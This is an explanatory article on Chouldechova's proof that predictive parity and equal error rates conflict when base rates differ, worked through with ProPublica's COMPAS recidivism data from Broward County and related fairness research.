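# Chouldechova's result on predictive parity and unequal error rates in recidivism prediction

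## The dispute over COMPAS and what each side measured

Chouldechova's result is a short mathematical proof about the scores that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. It shows that when two groups' recorded rates of reoffending differ, two reasonable tests of whether such a score treats them fairly come into conflict. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved it in 2016, during a public argument over a score called COMPAS. The news organisation ProPublica had examined several thousand defendants in one Florida county and reported that COMPAS was biased against Black people. Northpointe, the company that sells COMPAS, analysed the same data and reported that it was not. Both sides' central figures were correct, but they differed because the two sides had divided the same counts by different totals.

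### The score and the Florida data

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) gives a defendant a whole number from 1 to 10 for risk of recidivism, along with separate scores for violence and for failing to appear in court. Northpointe, which now trades as equivant, labels 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. COMPAS collects information from criminal records and from questions such as whether a parent ever went to prison and how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs. ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, the May 2016 article that began the dispute, reports that there are 137 items, none of them about race. Equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* says that most of these items do not enter the risk score. The company keeps the exact calculation secret. Tim Brennan, one of its founders, told ProPublica that it is hard to build a score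 without items that correlate with race, such as poverty and joblessness, because leaving them out reduces accuracy.

Broward County, which includes Fort Lauderdale, began using the score in 2008 as an alternative to building another jail. Nearly everyone arrested there gets a score soon after booking, and judges can see it when they decide on pretrial release. The county does not use it in sentencing. Its influence on release decisions is uncertain, because the judge who oversaw most of the release hearings told ProPublica that he had not relied on COMPAS for a couple of years.

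Through a public records request, ProPublica obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom the county had scored in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 with a pretrial assessment. Its reporters then downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the procedure. A check of 400 random cases turned up errors in 3.75 percent. ProPublica defined recidivism as a new arrest or charge within two years of being scored, the period in Northpointe's guide for practitioners, so someone who committed a crime and was never caught counts as a non-recidivist. It left out traffic tickets, arrests for missing a court date, and charges for crimes that predated the score. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) identified a mistake in the two-year data.

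### The counts

ProPublica's analysis of errors covers the 7,214 people for whom it had two full years of follow-up, of whom 6,150 were Black or white. ProPublica set the high-risk cutoff at 4, so defendants who scored above 4, including those with medium scores, count as high risk. Sorting each group by risk label and by recidivism gives four cells.

| | Low risk, no new arrest | High risk, no new arrest | Low risk, new arrest | High risk, new arrest | Total |
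|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 990 | 805 | 532 | 1,369 | 3,696 |
| White defendants | 1,139 | 349 | 461 | 505 | 2,454 |

Four ratios of these counts carry most of the dispute.

| Measure | Definition | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate, or prevalence (p) | Of the whole group, the share with a new arrest | 1,901 of 3,696 = 51% | 966 of 2,454 = 39% |
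| False positive rate (FPR) | Of those with no new arrest, the share labelled high risk | 805 of 1,795 = 45% | 349 of 1,488 = 23% |
| False negative rate (FNR) | Of those with a new arrest, the share labelled low risk | 532 of 1,901 = 28% | 461 of 966 = 48% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Of those labelled high risk, the share with a new arrest | 1,369 of 2,174 = 63% | 505 of 854 = 59% |

COMPAS gave a high-risk label to 805 Black defendants who had no new arrest. They made up 45 percent of all Black defendants with no new arrest, nearly double the white figure. They also made up 37 percent of all Black defendants labelled high risk, compared with 41 percent (349 of 854) for white defendants. The same errors therefore make COMPAS look much harsher on Black defendants or slightly harsher on white ones, depending on the denominator.

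The two kinds of ratio are easy to confuse, and ProPublica confused them at least once. Its follow-up article *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* states that white defendants labelled low risk were far more likely to face new charges than Black defendants with similarly low scores. The counts show the reverse. Of the 1,600 white defendants labelled low risk, 29 percent had a new arrest, against 35 percent of the 1,522 Black defendants with that label. The false negative rates show that, among defendants who had a new arrest, white defendants were more likely than Black defendants to have been labelled low risk.

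### ProPublica's case

ProPublica based its charge of bias on the false positive and false negative rates. Among people who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled high risk (45 percent against 23). Among those who were arrested again, white defendants were more likely to have been labeled low risk (48 percent against 28). COMPAS thus fails a criterion that Chouldechova calls error rate balance, which requires equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates across groups at a given cutoff.

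The article opened with two cases. Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old with a record of juvenile misdemeanors, had picked up a child's bicycle and scooter in the street and scored 8. Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old with armed robbery convictions, had shoplifted tools and scored 3. Two years later, Prater was in prison for another theft and Borden had no new charges. Reporters chose these two cases, and the article's argument rests mainly on the error rates.

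To test whether longer criminal records explained Black defendants' higher scores, ProPublica fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the odds of an outcome from several factors at once, to data on 6,172 defendants. After adjusting for age, sex, number of prior offences, charge severity and later recidivism, it found that Black defendants were still 45 percent more likely than white defendants to score above 4. This is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because COMPAS uses information that the regression left out. If that information helps to predict new arrests, the gap could remain even if the score overstated nobody's risk.

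### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe answered in July 2016 with a 37-page report. Its main objection, summarised in equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, was that ProPublica had chosen statistics that ignore the difference in base rates. If a larger share of one group is arrested again, a score that tracks risk will place more of that group above any cutoff, including more of those who are not arrested again. Northpointe called this pattern "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules". ProPublica quoted the passage and conceded that it was true but incomplete.

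A judge at a release hearing sees a score but does not know whether the defendant will be arrested again, so the judge cannot identify the people described by a rate computed only among those who were not rearrested. Northpointe said that the inaccurate predictions ProPublica had counted were of "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency". The judge can use the PPV, the chance that a person with a given label will reoffend, which was 63 percent for Black defendants and 59 percent for white defendants. Predictive parity means equal PPV across groups at a given cutoff. The four-point gap falls slightly short of parity, but it is about the largest one would attribute to chance in groups of this size. It also runs counter to ProPublica's argument, since Black defendants labelled high risk had new arrests slightly more often than white defendants with the same label.

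Northpointe's other main statistic was the AUC, the area under the ROC curve. An ROC curve plots the share of recidivists flagged as high risk against the false positive rate at each possible cutoff. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen person who had a new arrest has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, with ties counting as half. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Northpointe reported that COMPAS was equally accurate for both races by this measure, which it called accuracy equity. ProPublica objected that Northpointe had smoothed its ROC curves, although the score takes only ten values, and that the smoothing hid differences between the groups.

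A more basic limitation is that each group's AUC compares defendants only with others of the same race. Adding two points to every Black defendant's score would change neither AUC. Equal AUCs are therefore weak evidence that a score of 6 means the same risk of reoffending for Black and white defendants, so the PPV figures are the stronger part of Northpointe's case.

Northpointe objected that counting medium scores as high risk inflated the false positive rate. ProPublica replied in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* that a stricter cutoff makes the disparity starker. When only scores of 8 and above count as high risk, 16 percent of Black defendants with no new arrest were classified as high risk, compared with 5 percent of white defendants. The stricter cutoff lowers the rates for both groups, but the ratio between them grows from about two to about three.

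ProPublica's answer on base rates was less successful. It pointed to likelihood ratios, which measure how much a label changes the odds of a new arrest, regardless of the starting odds. A high-risk label multiplies those odds by 2.23 for a white defendant and by 1.61 for a Black defendant. ProPublica concluded from this that a white defendant with a higher score is more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. This doesn't follow, because the label raises the odds more for white defendants but from a lower starting point, and their probability of a new arrest ends up at 59 percent, compared with 63 percent for Black defendants. The likelihood ratios do support a narrower claim, that the label carries less information about Black defendants at this cutoff.

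### The test for calibration

In September 2016, the journal *Federal Probation* published *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* by the criminal justice researchers Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp. They argued that ProPublica had ignored the established standards for bias in educational and psychological testing. Under those standards, researchers check whether a given score corresponds to the same average outcome in each group. Chouldechova calls this property calibration, meaning that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate whatever their group.

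They tested for it with logistic regressions on 5,278 Black and white defendants from ProPublica's files. With only age and sex held equal, being Black multiplied the odds of a new arrest by 1.45. When they added the COMPAS score to the model, that factor fell to 1.09, which was not statistically significant, while each additional point of score multiplied the odds by 1.30. They also tested whether the effect of a point differed by race and found no difference. The raw figures are consistent with this. Among defendants labelled low risk, 29 percent of white and 35 percent of Black defendants were arrested again. The rates were 53 and 56 percent for those labelled medium risk, and 73 and 75 percent for those labelled high risk. The AUCs were 0.69 for white defendants and 0.70 for Black defendants.

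Failing to find a difference does not show that there is none, and a six-point gap in the low band is not negligible. Still, Black defendants had the higher recidivism rate in every band, so any miscalibration does not overstate their risk. Flores and colleagues were less persuasive on the error rates. They argued that moving the cutoff produces "a somewhat different pattern of results", but in their own recalculation the false positive rates were 42 percent for Black defendants and 22 percent for white defendants at the lower cutoff, and 14 and 5 percent at the higher one. The disparity ProPublica reported thus appears at both cutoffs, though Flores and colleagues regarded it as the wrong thing to measure.

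### Chouldechova's paper

By the autumn, COMPAS had roughly passed the tests that its defenders preferred and clearly failed the one that ProPublica preferred. Chouldechova, then an assistant professor of statistics and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University, asked whether it could have passed them all. Her answer first appeared in October 2016 as a short paper, *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova 2016). A full version followed in February 2017, and the journal *Big Data* published it that year. Other researchers independently reached similar conclusions at about the same time. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and two colleagues had posted a related proof in September 2016.

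The two versions start from different fairness conditions. The short paper starts from calibration, which it calls test fairness, and treats equal PPV as a consequence, but calibration does not always produce equal PPV. Suppose that in both groups, half of the defendants who score 6 are arrested again, as are three quarters of those who score 9. If one group's high-risk defendants divide evenly between the two scores, its PPV is 62.5 percent. If four fifths of the other group's high-risk defendants score 6 and the rest score 9, its PPV is 55 percent, even though each score corresponds to the same rearrest rate in both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) accordingly separates calibration from predictive parity and bases the result on predictive parity alone. It shows that when two groups have different base rates, a score with the same PPV for both cannot also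 have the same false positive and false negative rates for both, except in degenerate cases such as a score that never wrongly labels anyone high risk.

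## Why equal predictive value forces unequal error rates

A group's base rate, PPV, false positive rate and false negative rate are all calculated from the same four counts, so any three of them determine the fourth. Chouldechova proves her result by writing down that relation and comparing two groups.

### The identity

In a group of N defendants with recidivism rate p, there are p × N recidivists and (1 − p) × N non-recidivists. At a single cutoff, the recidivists labelled high risk are true positives (TP) and the non-recidivists labelled high risk are false positives (FP).

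1. The high-risk label covers a share 1 − FNR of the recidivists, so TP = (1 − FNR) × p × N.
2. Among defendants with that label, recidivists and non-recidivists stand in the ratio PPV to 1 − PPV, so FP = TP × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
3. The false positive rate is the number of false positives divided by the number of non-recidivists, so FPR = FP / ((1 − p) × N).

Combining the three lines cancels N and leaves

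FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

The term p/(1 − p) is the odds of recidivism, or the number of recidivists in the group for each non-recidivist. It depends on the group and on how recidivism is recorded, so the score's designer cannot control it.

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people have base rates of 50 and 40 percent, and a score has a positive predictive value of 60 percent and a false negative rate of 40 percent in both.

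| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Recidivists | 500 | 400 |
| Recidivists labelled high risk (60% of them) | 300 | 240 |
| Non-recidivists labelled high risk (two for every three recidivists) | 200 | 160 |
| Non-recidivists | 500 | 600 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 26.7% |

Group B has fewer false positives than group A and more non-recidivists to divide them by, so its rate is lower.

The general result follows from dividing both sides of the identity by 1 − FNR, which shows that FPR/(1 − FNR) equals the odds of recidivism times (1 − PPV)/PPV. If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, FPR/(1 − FNR) must differ between them, so their false positive and false negative rates cannot both match.

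The identity does not determine which error rate differs between the groups, or by how much. Group A's false positive rate would fall to 26.7 percent, the same as group B's, if its false negative rate rose to 60 percent. At a false negative rate of 70 percent, its false positive rate would be 20 percent, lower than group B's. If the false negative rate were 90 percent in both groups, the false positive rates would be 6.7 and 4.4 percent. Their ratio would still be 1.5, but the gap would be only about two points. The algebra therefore does not imply Chouldechova's statement that the group with the higher base rate will "generally" have more false positives and fewer false negatives, though that is a reasonable expectation when one cutoff applies to everyone and one group has more high scores.

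There are a few exceptions. Chouldechova's 2016 version restricts the identity to values of PPV and p strictly between 0 and 1, a condition the 2017 version omits. If PPV is 1 in both groups, nobody is wrongly labelled high risk, so both false positive rates are zero and the false negative rates can match at any level. Such a score could still miss, for example, 40 percent of recidivists. If PPV is 0 in both groups, every recidivist is labelled low risk, so both false negative rates are 100 percent and the false positive rates can match. If nobody is labelled high risk, PPV is undefined. No recidivism score in use comes close to any of these cases.

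### Calibration and average scores

The 2016 version derived its result from calibration, which it wrongly assumed guarantees equal PPV at any cutoff. The 2017 version corrects this and notes that calibration does guarantee equal PPV when the score has only two values.

The mistake affects both the reasoning and the conclusion. A calibrated score can have equal error rates at a cutoff even when base rates differ. Suppose a score has four values, and the share of people who reoffend at each value is the same in both groups.

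| Share who reoffend at this score | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in group A | 260 | 220 | 280 | 240 | 50% |
| People in group B | 480 | 40 | 480 | 0 | 40% |

If the top two values count as high risk, the false positive rate is 32 percent in both groups (160 of 500 and 192 of 600) and the false negative rate is 28 percent in both (140 of 500 and 112 of 400). The PPVs are 69 and 60 percent. The example is contrived, but it shows that the result at a single cutoff requires predictive parity.

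Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, obtained an impossibility result from calibration by looking at average scores instead of labels. They treat each score as a probability and impose three conditions:

- Within each group, a share v of the people with score v reoffend. This is stricter than Chouldechova's calibration, which requires only that the share be the same in both groups.
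- Non-recidivists have the same average score in both groups.
- Recidivists have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or the available information predicts every outcome perfectly. The proof again uses one equation. Under calibration, the scores in a group add up to its number of recidivists. If the base rate is p, and non-recidivists average x and recidivists y, then (1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y). This has the same form as Chouldechova's identity, with average scores in place of error rates. When p differs between the groups, the only values of x and y that satisfy the equation for both are x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. In the four-value example, the groups have identical error rates at the cutoff, but their average scores differ, as the theorem requires. Non-recidivists average 0.40 in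 group A and 0.34 in group B, and recidivists average 0.60 and 0.50.

The two results overlap but differ in scope and assumptions. Chouldechova's concerns one cutoff and assumes only that the high-risk label has the same PPV in both groups. The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues covers scores with any number of values, but when there are only two labels, it also requires the low-risk label to correspond to the same rate of reoffending in both groups. This is why a score with a PPV of 1 that misses some recidivists is an exception to Chouldechova's result but not to theirs. Neither result depends on how the scores are produced, and Kleinberg and colleagues point out that theirs applies equally to human decision-makers.

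*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) extends this line of work from particular combinations of fairness criteria to lists of criteria in general. It proves that if two groups' data differ, a model can satisfy any finite list of criteria and still violate another one. It also proves that extending the list to cover every possible difference in the scores brings back the incompatibility that Kleinberg and colleagues found.

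### The identity applied to COMPAS

Chouldechova tested COMPAS against these criteria using ProPublica's data on 6,150 Black and white defendants. She plotted the recidivism rate at each of the ten scores, then the PPV and both error rates at every possible cutoff, with 95 percent confidence intervals. COMPAS was approximately calibrated. It satisfied predictive parity at cutoffs of 4 and above, but its error rates were unequal across the range of cutoffs.

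Predictive parity must fail at the lowest cutoffs. With a cutoff of 0, everyone counts as high risk, so each group's PPV equals its base rate, 51 or 39 percent, a gap of 12 points. The error rates match at that cutoff, but only because every non-recidivist is a false positive and no recidivist is a false negative.

Chouldechova also argued that the stricter cutoff of 7, which some of ProPublica's critics preferred, is poorly suited to the purpose because it misses many recidivists. Researchers studying such instruments have estimated that missing a recidivist is 2.6 to more than 15 times as serious as a false alarm.

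Any set of counts satisfies the identity, including ProPublica's at the cutoff of 4. Writing out the factors shows where the disparity in false positives comes from.

| | Black defendants | White defendants | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of recidivism, p/(1 − p) | 1.06 | 0.65 | 1.63 |
| (1 − PPV)/PPV | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Share of recidivists labelled high risk, 1 − FNR | 0.72 | 0.52 | 1.38 |
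| Product: false positive rate | 45% | 23% | 1.91 |

If the two groups had the same PPV and the same false negative rate, the difference in base rates alone would make the Black false positive rate 1.63 times the white one. The observed ratio is higher, at 1.91, because COMPAS at this cutoff labels a larger share of Black recidivists than white recidivists high risk, which raises the ratio more than the slightly higher Black PPV lowers it. Chouldechova describes the error differences that ProPublica reported as a "direct consequence" of using a score with predictive parity where base rates differ. Some difference does follow directly from those conditions, but its size and its split between false positives and false negatives also depend on where the cutoff falls in each group's range of scores.

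### How firm the parity is

At the cutoff of 4, the gap in PPV is 3.8 points. A standard test comparing two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.05, and the 95 percent interval for the gap is roughly zero to 7.7 points. The data are therefore as compatible with exact parity as with a gap twice the observed size.

Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, calculated a 95 percent interval of 1.8 to 5.8 points for the same gap. Because the interval excludes zero, they concluded that COMPAS violates predictive parity. The interval is probably too narrow. They describe their sample as 2,174 high-risk defendants of both races, but that is the number of high-risk Black defendants alone, and there were another 854 high-risk white defendants. The interval's width also matches what sampling error in the Black PPV alone would produce. The white PPV is less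 certain because it is based on only 854 people, and accounting for its sampling error makes the result borderline again.

The audit is more informative about variation within the groups. Tang and colleagues compared subgroups of Black defendants with white defendants as a whole and found higher PPVs among Black men, especially those under 25, and a lower PPV among Black women. The same reservation about the white benchmark applies, but subgroup PPVs can evidently be both above and below the white PPV when the overall gap is four points.

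Barenstein found that ProPublica's two-year file contains too large a share of recidivists. Correcting this lowers the overall recidivism rate from 45.1 to 36.2 percent and changes the PPVs, but it barely changes the false positive and false negative rates. The PPVs of 63 and 59 percent are therefore probably too high, so the evidence for parity is somewhat less reliable than the evidence for unequal errors.

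### Three ways to adjust the score

Because the base rates are fixed, a designer who wants more equality has to choose which measure to leave unequal. Chouldechova sets out three options: keep PPV equal and match the false positive rates, keep PPV equal and match the false negative rates, or match both error rates and let PPV differ. The identity shows what each option would mean for Black defendants if the figures for white defendants stayed at a false positive rate of 23 percent, a false negative rate of 48 percent and a PPV of 59 percent.

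| Black defendants | FPR | FNR | PPV | Number labelled high risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS as it stands | 45% | 28% | 63% | 2,174 |
| Equal PPV and equal FPR | 23% | 68% | 59% | 1,030 |
| Equal PPV and equal FNR | 38% | 48% | 59% | 1,681 |
| Equal FPR and equal FNR | 23% | 48% | 70% | 1,415 |

Chouldechova calculates that matching the false positive rates while holding PPV at 59 percent would raise the false negative rate to about 70 percent, which she calls a substantial drop in accuracy. Raising the cutoff for Black defendants would normally raise their PPV, because the people still above it are those at highest risk. To keep PPV down at 59 percent, a designer would have to discard information and give low-risk labels to some people whose scores indicate that they are likely to reoffend.

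Letting PPV differ between groups avoids that waste. With both error rates matched, the high-risk label would apply to about 421 Black non-recidivists, the same number as when PPV and the false positive rates are equal, but to 994 Black recidivists instead of 609. Chouldechova suggests that this may be preferable "at least in some cases", and that separate cutoffs for each group are one way to do it.

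Chouldechova tried something similar on the Broward County data. She told ProPublica in 2016 that reinterpreting the COMPAS scores so that they were wrong equally often about both groups left the white PPV at 59 percent and raised the Black PPV from 63 to 69 percent. The identity gives 70 percent if the error rates match exactly, which may be impossible with a score that has only ten values. ProPublica reported the change as an improvement in accuracy for Black defendants. It was an improvement in the narrow sense of PPV, but if the white labels stayed the same, the share of Black recidivists labelled low risk must have risen from 28 percent to about 48 percent.

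### Near-equality

Few people would call a score unfair because its PPVs differed by one point, so it matters how much of the conflict remains when approximate equality is enough. In an approximate version of their theorem, Kleinberg and colleagues proved that if all three of their conditions nearly hold, then either the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. Relaxing the conditions by a very small amount therefore does not remove the conflict, but the theorem does not settle what happens at a tolerance of five or ten points.

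Chouldechova plotted the combinations of error rates possible for Black defendants when their positive predictive value (PPV) may differ from that of white defendants by up to 5, 10 or 12.5 points. She found that the range of combinations was quite large even at small tolerances, but a large range is not much help unless it includes error rates close to those for white defendants. If PPV could differ by five points and the Black false negative rate equaled the white one, the Black false positive rate could fall no lower than 31 percent, eight points above the white rate. With a ten-point tolerance, it could fall to 25 percent.

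In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022) allowed PPV, the false positive rate and the false negative rate all to differ somewhat between two groups. They counted the combinations of these measures that satisfy the identity for both groups, in steps of one percentage point, over a wide range of base rates. They found 3,640 combinations when the measures had to match exactly and 199,314 when each could differ by up to ten points. With a tolerance of five points, they found solutions for base rates up to 10 points apart, and in some cases up to 20. Solutions were most common when both base rates were near 50 percent. They are unsure how well these particular figures generalise.

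Bell and colleagues also searched for solutions in five real datasets on subjects such as school exams, loans and employment, but not in COMPAS. In 29 of 32 pairings of an outcome with a sensitive attribute, they could select a set of people that met all three tolerances without lowering PPV. Because the selection procedure had access to the outcomes, this shows only that an acceptable set of labels exists. They leave open how to find a model that would produce such labels without knowing the outcomes in advance.

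COMPAS as it stands is far outside such tolerances, with gaps of 21 points in false positive rates and 20 in false negative rates. Its base rates, 12 points apart and close to 50 percent, are within the range where Bell and colleagues found solutions. Chouldechova's rebalanced version roughly meets a ten-point tolerance, with a PPV gap close to the limit. A five-point tolerance is only just attainable if the labels for white defendants stay the same. Black defendants would need a PPV of about 64 percent, a false positive rate of about 28 percent and a false negative rate of 52 or 53 percent. Both error rates would be higher for Black defendants than under the version that matches the two groups' error rates exactly, and the only gain would be a PPV closer to that of white defendants.

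## How unequal error rates become unequal penalties

A false high-risk label harms a defendant only if someone acts on it. In the second half of her paper, Chouldechova therefore assumes a simple rule for turning labels into penalties and calculates how much more punishment one group would receive under it. She uses "penalty" loosely, for anything from a prison sentence to the amount of bail. Statutes in Pennsylvania and Virginia already let judges use recidivism scores at sentencing, if the sentence stays within the accepted guidelines.

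### The MinMax rule

Suppose the guidelines for an offence allow any penalty between a minimum and a maximum. Under a rule that Chouldechova calls MinMax, every defendant labelled high risk gets the maximum and everyone else gets the minimum. (The formula in the 2017 version appears to have the two penalties swapped, but the proof and the 2016 version agree on this reading.) In any set of defendants,

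average penalty = minimum + (maximum − minimum) × share labelled high risk.

When one average is subtracted from another, the first term cancels. The gap is therefore the width of the range times the difference in the shares labelled high risk. Among people who do not reoffend, that share is the false positive rate. Among people who do, it is 1 − FNR. The extra penalty for Black defendants is therefore

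- (maximum − minimum) × (Black FPR − white FPR) among non-recidivists, and
- (maximum − minimum) × (white FNR − Black FNR) among recidivists.

The average penalties below are in months, based on a range of 0 to 12 months and the COMPAS error rates at the cutoff of 4. The gaps come from unrounded figures.

| | Black defendants | White defendants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new arrest | 5.4 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
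| New arrest | 8.6 | 6.3 | 2.4 |

Black defendants with no new arrest would serve, on average, only 0.9 months less than white defendants who were arrested again. Yet the rule does not use race, and any two defendants with the same label and range get the same penalty.

For some minor offences, the choice is between incarceration and a community sanction. Chouldechova points out that in these cases the ratio of the false positive rates carries over to incarceration, so a Black non-recidivist would be 1.9 times as likely to go to jail as a white one. The gap in sentence length depends instead on the difference between the rates, which can shrink as the ratio grows. At the stricter cutoff, with false positive rates of 16 and 5 percent, the ratio is higher, but the gap in average sentence between Black and white non-recidivists falls to about 1.3 months.

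The mathematics is simple, since a rule that ties penalties to labels will pass on any difference in labels. It is useful because, combined with the impossibility result, it shows that at least one of the two penalty gaps must remain when PPV is equal and base rates differ. Of the three adjustments to the score, only matching both error rates closes both gaps. Matching the false positive rates while holding PPV at the white level would leave Black recidivists serving 2.4 months less than white recidivists, the reverse of the present gap.

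Chouldechova also proves that the penalty gap cannot exceed the width of the penalty range times the share of the two groups' score distributions that does not overlap, because the proportions of each group above the cutoff cannot differ by more than that share. For Black and white defendants as a whole, the share is 24.5 percent, so the gap in the 12-month example can be at most 2.94 months. The cutoff of 4 produces a gap of 2.88 months.

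### Defendants with short records

Chouldechova compared the false positive rates of the two racial groups at different numbers of prior offences, first for all defendants and then for those charged only with misdemeanours. In both groups the rate rose with the number of priors, but considerable gaps between the groups remained even among defendants with few or no priors, so longer criminal records do not fully explain the difference. Defendants with little or no record are also the most likely candidates for a community sanction. The penalty formulas apply within any such subgroup, as long as its members face the same range of penalties.

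She then fitted two logistic regressions to the non-recidivists alone, with a high-risk label as the outcome. With race as the only factor, a Black defendant's odds of a false high-risk label were 2.6 times a white defendant's. Adjusting for age, sex, number of priors and whether the charge was a misdemeanour reduced the figure to 1.72, which was still statistically significant. These are ratios of odds, so they overstate the ratio of probabilities. Multiplying the odds for white defendants, whose false positive rate was 23 percent, by 1.72 gives a rate of about 35 percent, compared with the 45 percent observed for Black defendants. By this rough estimate, the four factors account for nearly half of the gap.

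In the same model, each additional prior raised the odds of a false high-risk label by about a third, and each additional year of age lowered them by about 8 percent. Men had odds about a quarter lower than women with the same age, record and charge. Charge severity made no clear difference once the model included the other factors.

Rearrest rates may differ by race even among people of the same age and record, so the remaining factor of 1.72, like ProPublica's regression, does not show that COMPAS overstates Black defendants' risk. If rearrest rates do differ, equal PPV within the subgroup would require unequal error rates there too. The regression does rule out the simpler explanation that the gap comes entirely from the listed factors, at least as the model includes them.

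In the 2016 version of the paper, Chouldechova warned that two groups can have equal error rates overall but unequal rates among defendants with similar records. Anyone who wants to balance error rates must therefore first decide how finely to divide the defendants.

### A simulation with Pennsylvania's guidelines

The 12-month example assumes the same sentencing range for every defendant. To see what happens when the range depends on the offence, Chouldechova applied Pennsylvania's sentencing matrix to the Broward County defendants. The matrix sets the range from two scores, one for the gravity of the offence and one for the defendant's prior record. She matched five Florida charge degrees, from second-degree misdemeanours to first-degree felonies, to gravity scores of 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8. The Florida data lacked the detail to assign prior record scores reliably, so she gave every defendant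 a score of 1.

She ran the simulation under MinMax and under a second rule, interpolation, which avoids the jump at the cutoff. It raises the penalty in equal steps with the COMPAS score s:

penalty = minimum + (s − 1)/9 × (maximum − minimum).

If the range is 0 to 12 months, a defendant who scores 4 would get 4 months and one who scores 5 would get 5.3 months. Under MinMax, they would get 0 and 12 months.

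Under both rules, Black defendants received longer sentences on average than white defendants, among both recidivists and non-recidivists. The differences were statistically significant at the 0.01 level for every charge degree except first-degree felonies, which had too few cases to tell. So the disparity does not depend on having a single cutoff. Under interpolation, the gap at each charge level is one ninth of the range times the difference in average scores, so the relevant comparison is between average scores among people with the same outcome, as in the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues.

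The simulation is a weak forecast of real sentences. Both rules are hypothetical, and neither gives the judge any discretion. The defendants came from a county that does not use COMPAS in sentencing. The simulation also gives every defendant the same prior record score, one of the two inputs to the actual matrix, so the simulated gaps omit any effect of prior records on the sentencing ranges. This isolates the effect of the risk score, as intended, but the resulting number of months does not apply directly to Pennsylvania or Florida.

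### Uses of the score that break the link

The argument assumes that a high score brings a harsher penalty. Chouldechova names an exception, the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, which federal courts use to guide efforts to reduce the risk posed by people under supervision after conviction. If a high score brings drug treatment or help with finding work, people wrongly rated high risk get help they did not need, and people wrongly rated low risk miss help that might have prevented a new offence. With error rates like those of COMPAS, white recidivists would miss that help more often than Black recidivists. But many programmes combine help with closer surveillance, so it is less clear which group the errors would harm more.

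The formulas also assume that judges follow the score. If judges followed it in half of all cases, and their other decisions averaged out the same for both groups, the gaps in penalties would halve. Judges who depart from the score more often for one group than for the other could shrink the gaps further or widen them. The formulas cannot show which would happen, and Chouldechova's data contain no sentences or release decisions. The judge who oversaw most of Broward's release hearings had said that he no longer relied on COMPAS, so the gap it causes there could be close to zero. County officials told ProPublica in 2016 that they had not changed how they used the scores in response to its findings or the research that followed.

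### Penalties that change behaviour

So far the base rates have been fixed, but one purpose of a penalty is to change how people behave. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, let the base rates respond. In their model, each person decides whether to comply with a rule, and complying has a private cost that varies from person to person. A classifier then sees a noisy signal of that choice and gives a favourable or an unfavourable label. The "stakes" are the difference in value between the two labels. A person complies if the cost is no more than

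stakes × (chance of a favourable label after complying − chance of one after not complying).

They satisfy both fairness criteria in two steps. First, they equalise the error rates by adding some randomness to the classifier's decisions. Then they adjust the stakes for each group until the same share of both groups complies. When the groups have equal base rates and error rates, their PPV is also equal, so the conflict Chouldechova identified disappears.

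The second step can require different stakes for different groups. In one of Penn and Patty's examples, the second group's compliance costs follow the same bell curve as the first's, shifted up by one unit. With no incentive, 50 percent of the first group and 16 percent of the second comply. If complying raises the chance of a favourable label by 40 percentage points, the second group needs stakes of 2.5 units to reach 50 percent, while the first reaches it with stakes of zero. No common level of stakes could equalise compliance, because fewer members of the second group would comply at any given level.

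Equal shares of both groups can sometimes comply without unequal stakes. If costs vary more in one group than in the other, there may be a level of incentive at which the shares match. In a second example, they match at 84 percent, with the same positive stakes for everyone. In a third, they match only if the favourable label carries a penalty, which discourages compliance and lowers it to 16 percent in both groups.

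In sentencing, the first example would mean a wider gap between the penalties for high and low risk in one racial group than in the other. If a legislature widened the gap by raising the maximum, that group's average penalty would go up even though the error rates were equal, and the disparity in Chouldechova's formulas would return through the penalties instead of the error rates. The model also fits recidivism scores poorly. It suits tax compliance or eligibility for benefits, where people know that a classifier will assess what they do, and Penn and Patty exclude behaviour that is already fixed, such as past criminal history. COMPAS scores defendants before the two years in which a new arrest would count, largely on facts that they can no longer change. The threat of a harsher penalty might still deter some people, but the paper has no data on whether it does.

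### Disparate impact in US law

Chouldechova uses "disparate impact" for a penalty policy's unintended and disproportionate adverse effect on one group, and measures it by the gap in average penalty between groups. In US employment disputes, showing a disparate effect is only the first of three steps described in Hinckley Allen's *DOJ and EEOC Shake Up Employment Discrimination Landscape*. Once the plaintiff has shown that a particular practice has such an effect, the employer can defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. If that defence succeeds, the plaintiff must identify an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact. The penalty formulas bear on the first step, but they cannot show whether the practice is justified or whether such an alternative exists.

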